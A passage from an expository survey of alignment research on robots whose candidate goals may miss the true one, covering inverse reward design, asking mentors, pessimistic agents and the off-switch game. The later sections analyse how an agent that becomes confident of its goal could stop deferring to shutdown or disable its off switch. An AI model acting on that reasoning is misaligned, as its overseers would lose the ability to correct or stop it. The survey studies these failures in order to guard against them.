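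Armstrong thinks a designer can be less careful about other things. For example, misjudging how many of the possibly necessary variables really are necessary only multiplies part of the utility function by a constant, which tends to matter much less. A variable can also go into more than one category, so a designer who suspects that a desirable good is necessary can enter it as both desirable and necessary. This advice is useful, but it doesn't help if nobody suspects that the good is necessary.

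### When the designer's mistakes repeat

Realizability applies to the robot's model of the person as well as to its list of goals. Inverse reward design treats a designer's errors as independent, so it can fail when the designer keeps making the same error.

The danger grows with the number of observations. When Alice carelessly wrote a proxy that sent the robot across the grass, a robot that assumed she had little skill (β = 0.1) became only 58 percent sure that grass was harmless. But suppose her test display draws grass and dirt in the same colour, so she makes the same mistake on every map. If the robot multiplies the likelihoods, it becomes 96 percent sure after ten such maps and 99.8 percent sure after twenty.

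The true goal was in the candidate set. If Alice's errors had been independent at that β, she would have written the bad proxy for only about 40 percent of the maps, and the evidence would slowly have favoured the true goal. Assuming that she is careless therefore protects the robot from a few mistakes, but not if she keeps making the same one.

### Too few features or too many

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested what happens when a robot has the wrong list of features. In their simulations, a person ordered an action in each round, usually a good one but not always the best. The robot estimated her preferences from all her orders so far and took the action that best fit them, even if she had ordered a different one. Each round offered ten actions with ten features, all drawn at random. The researchers measured how much more reward the robot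 earned than one that always obeyed.

A robot with superfluous features still did better than one that simply obeyed, and in the long run it gained as much as a robot with the right features, since it could learn to give the extra ones no weight. It also obeyed more often than it would have with the right features. A robot with missing features overrode the person more often than it should have, and could end up worse than one that simply obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that including too many features is far better than including too few. However, their robot acted on a single best estimate, and extra features do much more harm under a worst-case rule.

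They also found a way for the robot to detect that its model may be missing a feature. Suppose the model has two features, and the three available actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both. No pair of weights makes the middle action the best. If the person orders it, either she has made a mistake or she cares about something other than those two features.

Their robot obeys the first ten orders whatever they are. For each one, it checks whether the preferences it infers from that order alone would lead it to choose the same action. If the check fails too often, it keeps obeying indefinitely. Otherwise it starts using its own judgement. This robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

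The test is weak at detecting a robot whose model is only slightly wrong. If the robot knows only one feature, then only the actions with the most and the least of it can ever be best, so most orders given for other reasons will look inexplicable. But with ten randomly drawn actions and nine features, every action is best under some choice of weights. A robot missing just one of the ten features would therefore find an explanation for every order and pass the test.

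### Lowering confidence when nothing fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the robot a graded way to detect that the true goal may not be among its candidates. Most models that infer a person's goal from her behaviour fix β, the measure of how closely her choices follow her goal, in advance. Here the robot infers β along with the goal. The estimate is high if some candidate explains what she did and low if none does, because her behaviour then looks like noise under all of them. The lower β is, the less the robot learns from what she did.

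In one study, twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot could consider 19 weightings of three features, which were efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weighting with high confidence. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the robot spread probability over all 19 weightings at the lowest values of β, as intended.

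When the person's starting position was moved, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot wrongly inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. It would behave well as long as the person and the laptop stayed where they were. The opposite error also occurred, when a demonstration looked unclear even though the robot had the right feature. The robot's formula for staying near the table rewarded lowering the cup to table height at once, but people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration often fit the formula poorly. Combining all twelve demonstrations corrected this error.

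For physical corrections, the robot estimates β by comparing how hard the person pushed with the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the features it knows. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, while someone straightening a tilted cup twists it sideways, which may lower it a little, but very inefficiently. In pushes recorded from a second group of twelve people, β was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017).

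A third group of twelve then corrected the arm while it learned. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task but not in the other.

| The robot has the relevant feature | Estimating β, compared with a fixed β |
|---|---|
| Yes | No significant difference in regret (p = 0.9991) |
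| No | Significantly lower regret (p = 0.001) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β. The only improvement was that the robot avoided learning the wrong things. A robot with no feature for the cup's angle never learned to hold it upright, but it no longer changed its height above the table whenever somebody straightened the cup.

Milli's robot defers to the person once it suspects that all its candidates are wrong. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working together with a person stop and ask, but they also think that an assistive robot may reasonably discard a correction it can't explain and carry on. Discarding the correction makes sense if it was a clumsy bump, but is the wrong response if the person was protecting something the robot has no concept of. A low β doesn't distinguish these cases. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method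 can't tell a missing goal from a wrong model of how people behave.

They consider another limitation more basic. A more expressive candidate set is more likely to contain a wrong candidate that explains any one input, so a misspecified set looks like a good set with slightly noisy data. Many varied inputs are then needed to show that no single candidate explains them all. This matters for large neural reward models, which can fit almost any small set of judgements.

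### Recent methods still start from a list

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) and a sequel address a milder problem, in which the robot has the right features but the person's teaching neglected some of them. The first paper uses the fact that a feature varies much less between demonstrations when people attend to it than when they neglect it. Its robot identifies the features whose variation suggests neglect, says which one it is unsure about, and requests new demonstrations.

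In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations collected this way raised a normalized reward score by 0.021 on average. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and letting people watch the robot's current behaviour first lowered it by 0.016. The effects are small but statistically clear. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested whether the explanation helps people, not whether the robot can detect the right feature.

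The sequel, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has people choose between two trajectories instead. The robot discards what the demonstrations implied about neglected features, so that its questions focus on those features. Averaged over 20 simulated cases, this method did 13.0 percent better than a standard one after five questions, and 30.8 percent better in the most favourable case.

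Both methods assume that the relevant features are on a list, and both use a language model to judge which of them matter for the task. The earlier method removes any feature the model rejects. The later one shrinks each feature's weight towards zero, more strongly the more irrelevant the model rates it. This spares people pointless questions about apples and forks, but if the model wrongly rates a feature as irrelevant, all the candidates will give it little or no weight. Merker and colleagues note that errors in the diagnosis carry over into the robot's beliefs.

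Learning can also remove the true goal from a set that once contained it. Some methods discard every candidate inconsistent with an answer, so a false answer can eliminate the true one. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) reports that earlier methods of this kind are highly vulnerable to false answers and work only with weighted sums of preset features.

### Making the set bigger

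Armstrong, replying to Demski, proposes including so many candidates that the true goal must be among them. He defines the desired utility function as the output of a procedure that constructs it from evidence about human preferences, so the set contains it by definition, as long as the set is "massive enough". This secures realizability in theory but moves the risk into the procedure, whose assumptions about how behaviour reveals preferences could themselves be only nearly right.

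A very large set of candidates also makes it harder to choose a rule of caution. Suppose a task is worth 5 and changes 20 unfamiliar features by one unit each, and the candidates include every combination of weights of +1 and −1 on those features. If the combinations are equally likely, the average weight on each feature is zero, so averaging ignores the unfamiliar features and scores the task at 5. Maximin uses the candidate under which all 20 changes are bad and scores the task at −15, so the robot does nothing.

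The same happens in general. If every candidate's opposite is also in the set, any plan that some candidate scores above the baseline has another that scores it below. Maximin can then never leave the baseline. Evidence rules out the opposites for familiar features, but for unfamiliar ones it hasn't had the chance. (Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, whose work comes up in the next section, let a pessimistic agent hand such decisions to a human mentor.)

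To take a useful middle course, the robot needs some belief about features that nobody has thought of. If it assumes that unexplained changes do slightly more harm than good on average, with a penalty of 0.1 per unit, the task scores 3 and the robot goes ahead, though it would prefer a way of doing the task that disturbed less. This resembles an impact measure. The figure of 0.1 needs some basis, and it will be badly wrong for the rare feature that matters as much as oxygen.

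### Noticing that a concept has stopped fitting

Armstrong proposes letting the system add missing variables as its knowledge grows. He calls the underlying problem *model splintering*. A concept that was clear in an old model of the world can become ambiguous in a newer one, because features that always occurred together no longer do. Alice's robot may learn "grass" from places where everything green and soft was also alive. When it encounters artificial turf, her penalty may or may not apply, depending on whether she wanted to protect plants or keep the wheels clean.

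*Concept extrapolation* tries to extend the old concept sensibly. The system looks for several versions of the concept that fit the old data but differ on the new, then acts cautiously or asks which one people meant. The two-sensor version of Lavaland was a small example, since the sensors agreed in training and disagreed over lava. In 2022 Armstrong and colleagues at the company Aligned AI proposed a similar test for image classifiers. The training photographs show happy faces with the word "happy" written on them and sad faces with the word "sad". Other photographs, without labels, mix up the words and expressions, and the system has to discover that it can sort them by word or by expression.

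This answers part of the objection, because the candidate set can grow after deployment. But the test supplies photographs in which one feature appears without the other, whereas a robot has to encounter such cases, and be able to perceive the difference, before it can learn from them. If its sensors cannot detect the fumes, it will not form a separate concept of air quality.

### Hypotheses that leave some things open

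Demski's instinct was to do without realizability. He expected this to be more robust, partly because people don't exactly have utility functions. The most developed theory of this kind is *infra-Bayesianism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything that could happen, while an infra-Bayesian one can be a set of distributions, which amounts to a partial description of the world. The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected utility across the set, much as people do in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory.

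The robot that doesn't know about sleep could then use the hypothesis that the chance of coffee on any morning is between 30 and 70 percent, without explaining why. This hypothesis is true. The robot would keep both drinks in stock and would not have to become 98 percent sure of a falsehood. At least one hypothesis still has to be true, but a partial description is far easier to get right than a complete one.

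However, the basic theory concerns uncertainty about the world and takes the agent's utility function as given. Extending it to uncertain goals would mean allowing a hypothesis to leave the value of some features unspecified. If nothing limits how bad an unspecified value could be, a robot that plans for the worst case would reject any plan that might affect those features, and would again be paralyzed. A limit such as "no unfamiliar change is worse than breaking a vase" would let the robot act, but someone would have to know that this is true of the real objective.

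## The cost of caution and the option of asking

An agent that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Alice's robot saw neither in training. Suppose its prior gives a 90 percent chance that the pot is worth 100 and a 10 percent chance that touching it costs 10, and that reaching it takes two extra steps. Touching it scores −12 in the worst case and walking past scores 0, so a robot that follows the worst-case rule walks past. It would do the same if the pot were worth a million. (Minimax regret would send it to the pot, because walking past risks a shortfall of 98 and touching it risks only 12.)

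Whether a cautious system can keep up with a bolder one depends largely on whether losses are recoverable. In the earlier comparison of rules, Plan A scored 20 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, and doing nothing ranked higher under maximin. Over ten separate gambles like Plan A, an agent that always gambles has about a 93 percent chance of finishing ahead of one that never does. But if a single loss is fatal, the bold agent has a 65 percent chance of ruin over those ten gambles. Where several developers compete, the bold systems that have been lucky so far will look better than the cautious ones.

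### Paying for values nobody holds

In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), Armstrong uses evidence to set how cautious an agent should be. A robot in a grid loses a point for every turn it takes to reach a flag, and objects of six unfamiliar types lie in the way. From a few labelled examples, it learns that people value about one type in six, and that it loses 10 points for crushing a valued object. It therefore takes a nine-turn route and crushes two objects, with an expected score of about −12.3.

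Armstrong then supposes that people have raised their estimate from one type in twelve to one in nine and then to one in six, underestimating every time. The robot can extrapolate to one in three, so it takes a longer route that crushes only one object. Two thirds of the types are still worthless, so much of this extra care goes to protecting objects that have no value.

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected in the comments that this could waste a lot of resources. If the AI never resolves its uncertainty, it will keep devoting them to values that people might have had but don't. Armstrong replied that the uncertainty never fully goes away. He prefers to call it fuzziness, because even complete knowledge of the universe and human brains wouldn't remove it. He accepts the loss to avoid a probable disaster, and thinks the loss is smaller if human values have diminishing returns.

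The case for hedging between possible goals depends on how value grows with resources and how likely each goal is to be right. Suppose an AI divides its resources equally among ten candidate goals, one of which is right. People get 10 percent of the possible value if value is proportional to resources, and 32 percent if it grows with their square root. In the square-root case, if a wrong bet is worth nothing, the equal split beats betting everything on the most likely candidate only when that candidate has less than a 32 percent chance of being right. Hedging is therefore worthwhile when the candidates are about equally plausible, but it gives up a lot of expected value when one of them stands out.

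Wei Dai's other objection is harder to answer. An AI with a permanently fuzzy goal may hinder people trying to work out their own values, because once they do, they might want to switch it off or change its goal. Preventing this requires the AI to be *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down, and its safety would then come mostly from its corrigibility. Armstrong had earlier described his proposal as closer to a design for low-impact agents than for corrigible ones, and his later replies didn't address this objection.

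### Choosing what to ask

The robot could instead ask Alice about the pot. If asking loses one point and she answers correctly, asking scores 87.2 on average, compared with 87.0 for touching the pot without asking. The worst score from asking is −1, when she says to leave the pot alone. But walking past scores 0 in every case, so a robot that strictly maximizes its worst-case score won't ask. An agent that asks therefore needs a separate rule for when to do so.

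Mindermann and colleagues ask the designer to pick the best of a few reward functions, and they choose each question by how much they expect the answer to reveal. Alice's reward for her flight assistant didn't show how she felt about overnight flights, so the method offers her two rewards that don't account for layovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the $7 nonstop to both, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

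The expected information from a question is

H(answer) − average of H(answer | true objective)

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Suppose the robot considers two answers equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. If Alice would give one answer 90 percent of the time under one candidate objective and the other answer 90 percent of the time under another, the question is worth 0.53 bits. If she would be tossing a coin under both candidates, it is worth nothing, although her answer is just as hard to predict.

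Mindermann and colleagues tested this with a simulated designer, on a choice among 100 flights and on a 10-by-10 grid of hot and cold objects. After as few as five questions, small questions led to better performance in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, even when they were chosen at random. The ordinary method learned more from the first answer, but it only has the designer pick the best reward, whereas answers to small questions also show how the designer ranks the others. Choosing the most informative questions improved the results substantially.

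In another version of the method, the robot asks the designer to set one or a few weights while the others stay fixed. These simple linear questions let the robot learn objectives with hundreds of interactions between features. But when it wrongly assumed that the true objective was linear, it became confident and still performed badly. It also can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment, so it couldn't have asked Alice about lava.

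Liampas addresses this by asking each question in a batch of environments, with new features appearing in later batches. The person answers separately for each environment, so one question can require ten answers. In his tests, the single-environment method came close to the best possible performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true objective. His method identified it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches, or about 40 when every batch introduced new features. All these answers came from a simulated person who knew the true objective. Real people find their true objective much harder to consult.

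In Liampas's experiments, the cautious planner took safe routes that earned much less reward while the robot was unsure of the objective. This loss disappeared at about the time an ordinary planner, which used the average reward, also became optimal, so caution loses less reward if the robot can learn quickly. When the planner heavily penalized variance or used the lowest of 100 sampled rewards, the robot tended to stay near its starting point. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and warns that an extreme penalty could even make a robot prefer a harmful action whose reward is certain.

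### Handing over to a mentor

With these methods, the agent asks in order to learn, whether or not acting would be dangerous. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor when it expects to do poorly on its own. The mentor can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent considers candidate *world-models*, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards after any sequence of actions.

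At each step, the agent ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share β of its belief. It then looks for the plan whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. Suppose three world-models have probabilities of 60, 25 and 15 percent. A familiar route scores 0.5 under all of them, while a new route scores 0.9 under the first two and 0.1 under the third. With β at 0.8, the agent keeps only the first two models and takes the new route, but with β at 0.9 it keeps all three and takes the familiar one. Unlike plain maximin, this rule can ignore a world-model with a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

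To decide whether to hand over to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world. It hands over if that reward exceeds its own worst-case score by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case score is zero. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.9, the agent's worst-case score is 0.3, and the margin is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 2, the agent hands over 30 percent of the time.

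Cohen and Hutter's main theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E that satisfies the theorem's conditions, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w_E

Here w_E is the prior probability of a pessimistic world-model that matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Because the two match until then, no evidence before E can count against the pessimistic model. If β is high enough to keep it in the set, any plan that would immediately cause E has a worst-case score of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or, if every plan scores zero, hands over to the mentor.

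Nobody has to describe E or even recognize it as bad. But the set of world-models must contain the true one and every other world-model within certain limits on computing time and memory. A program within similar limits must also be able to detect E. Cohen and Hutter further assume that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive minimum.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w_E is one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee needs β to be at least 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act for a while first lowers the required β, because w_E rises in proportion to the probability of the true world-model. If that probability rises from one in a thousand to 0.9, a β of 0.999991 is enough. Computation is a bigger obstacle. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only when the class of world-models is very simple.

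The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent also avoids the pot of gold until the mentor has touched one. The agent can still improve on its mentor in more ordinary ways. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is.

In the long run, the agent's expected reward at least approaches the mentor's, and the probability of handing over to the mentor falls to zero. This shows that pessimism needn't make an agent useless. But the result puts no limit on how long this takes, and it doesn't show that the agent could match a less cautious system that already outperforms the mentor.

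### How often an agent has to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, derive an explicit bound on the number of questions. At each of T steps, their agent either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. The product of these probabilities over all T steps is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent never observes the probabilities, just as a driver sees whether a crash happens but not how likely it was.

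They first prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into regions, and advice about one region doesn't help in another. Suppose there are 10,000 regions, the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and an agent acts a million times after asking about almost none of the regions. It guesses wrong about half the time, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about four in a million, even though the mentor's actions would have carried no risk.

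The agent can do much better under two assumptions. First, the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Second, the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations with an added risk of at most L times the distance between them, which Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm, which limits the number of mistakes. To limit the harm from each mistake, it asks the mentor whenever its situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take.

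*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lowers the bound on questions and extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward. In the paper's example, one action leads to high reward forever and another leads to low reward forever, and an agent that cannot ask has no way to tell which is which. With a mentor, the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both go to zero over time, even if it never sees the same situation twice. The shortfall is the difference between what the agent earns and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so permanent losses early on count against the agent even if it does its best afterwards.

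If describing a situation takes n dimensions, the number of questions the agent asks in T steps grows no faster than about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 paper and T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in the 2025 paper. The next table converts these growth rates into the share of a million steps on which the agent asks. It omits constants and logarithms, so it shows only how the bounds scale.

| Dimensions | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
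|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

With ten dimensions, the 2025 figure falls to 1 percent only after 10^44 steps. The theorems prove that an agent can eventually manage without its mentor, but for a complicated task that may come far too late to be useful. These are worst-case bounds, so an agent may do better in practice.

The safety guarantee holds for every pattern of risk that satisfies local generalization, much as a quantilizer's bound holds for every possible harm. The agent therefore doesn't need the true objective among its candidates, or any candidate objectives at all. But local generalization can fail. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray whose cancer risk jumps at 3 millimetres. Treating a 3.1-millimetre spot like a 3-millimetre one would then be a serious mistake, unless the agent's measure of distance reflects the jump.

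### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

In all these schemes the agent decides when to ask, but people may also need to stop an agent that hasn't asked. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would let them. The robot aims to do what is best for a person, but it doesn't know U, the value to her of an action it is considering. It can act at once, switch itself off for a score of 0, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

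If she is rational, she allows the action only when U is positive. Suppose the action is plan A. Acting at once scores 13 on average, but waiting scores 18, because she blocks the action whenever it would score −50. In general, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) E[−U | U < 0] }

which is the smaller of 18 and 5 in this case. An agent that merely averages over its candidate goals therefore has a reason to defer, without any rule of caution, as long as it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The earlier result that averaging ignores uncertainty assumed that the agent couldn't learn anything more about its goal.

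*The Off-Switch Game* relies on the person knowing something the robot doesn't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit: Nature chooses U and reveals it only to the person. If she makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, waiting scores 18 − 23e, so the robot stops waiting once e exceeds about 22 percent. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait for a person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

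The incentive also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1, waiting gains 0.40 when the standard deviation is 2, 0.08 when it is 1, and 0.004 when it is 0.5. A robot that is completely certain defers only to a perfectly rational person.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

MIRI raised the objection of *fully updated deference* against the research programme of Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. An uncertain agent lets people stop it because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But it would do even better to learn that information by observing them. Once it has learned all it expects to learn, an order to stop gives it no new information, so it has no further reason to obey.

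Suppose the agent's observations reduce the chance that plan A is harmful from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, and the person makes the wrong decision 1 percent of the time. Deferring to the person then prevents an average loss of about 0.05 but gives up about 0.20 through mistaken vetoes, so the agent acts without waiting. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so it has a reason to ask which colour people prefer but not whether they want paperclips.

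An agent that has learned what people want no longer needs to defer to them, because it will do what they want anyway. This holds if the true objective, or something close to it, was among the candidates and the agent correctly understood how people's behaviour reflects their goals. Otherwise the agent may be confident and wrong, like the robot that Mindermann and colleagues trained to assume a linear objective, and it would no longer defer to people when they most needed to stop it.

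Another possibility is to prevent the agent from ever becoming certain, as Armstrong's fuzziness would. His approach still requires the candidate goals to include what he calls a decent goal. Wei Dai doubted that any such scheme would produce deference, citing earlier work by Jessica Taylor, who had examined several ways for an AI to represent people's uncertainty about their own goals and concluded that none would make it corrigible. Milli's robot keeps obeying when its candidate goals can't explain a person's orders, so the true goal doesn't need to be among them, but its test can miss small omissions.

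Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent may be a better answer. Their theorem applies to disabling the off switch because that has never happened. However much the agent learns, it cannot rule out a world-model in which disabling the switch is followed by zero reward forever. This result requires a very high β and a set of candidate world-models that includes the true one, but it doesn't require the reward to capture what people want. Plaut and colleagues' agents don't need the true goal either, and they keep asking when they meet something unfamiliar enough. However, the theorems about these agents don't cover an order that the agent never asked for.

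*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the shutdown command part of the game. The robot can block a shutdown, cause one, or leave the decision to the person. The command acts as an emergency stop, and its value doesn't depend on the robot's task. "Non-Archimedean" utilities are ones in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. If obeying the command outranks any gain from the task in this way, learning more about the task gives the robot no reason to disobey, even if the true goal isn't among those it considers possible. But the designer then has to define what counts as a shutdown command, and that definition can also be slightly wrong. If it covers only a button press, the priority on obeying gives the robot no reason to stop for someone shouting from across the room.
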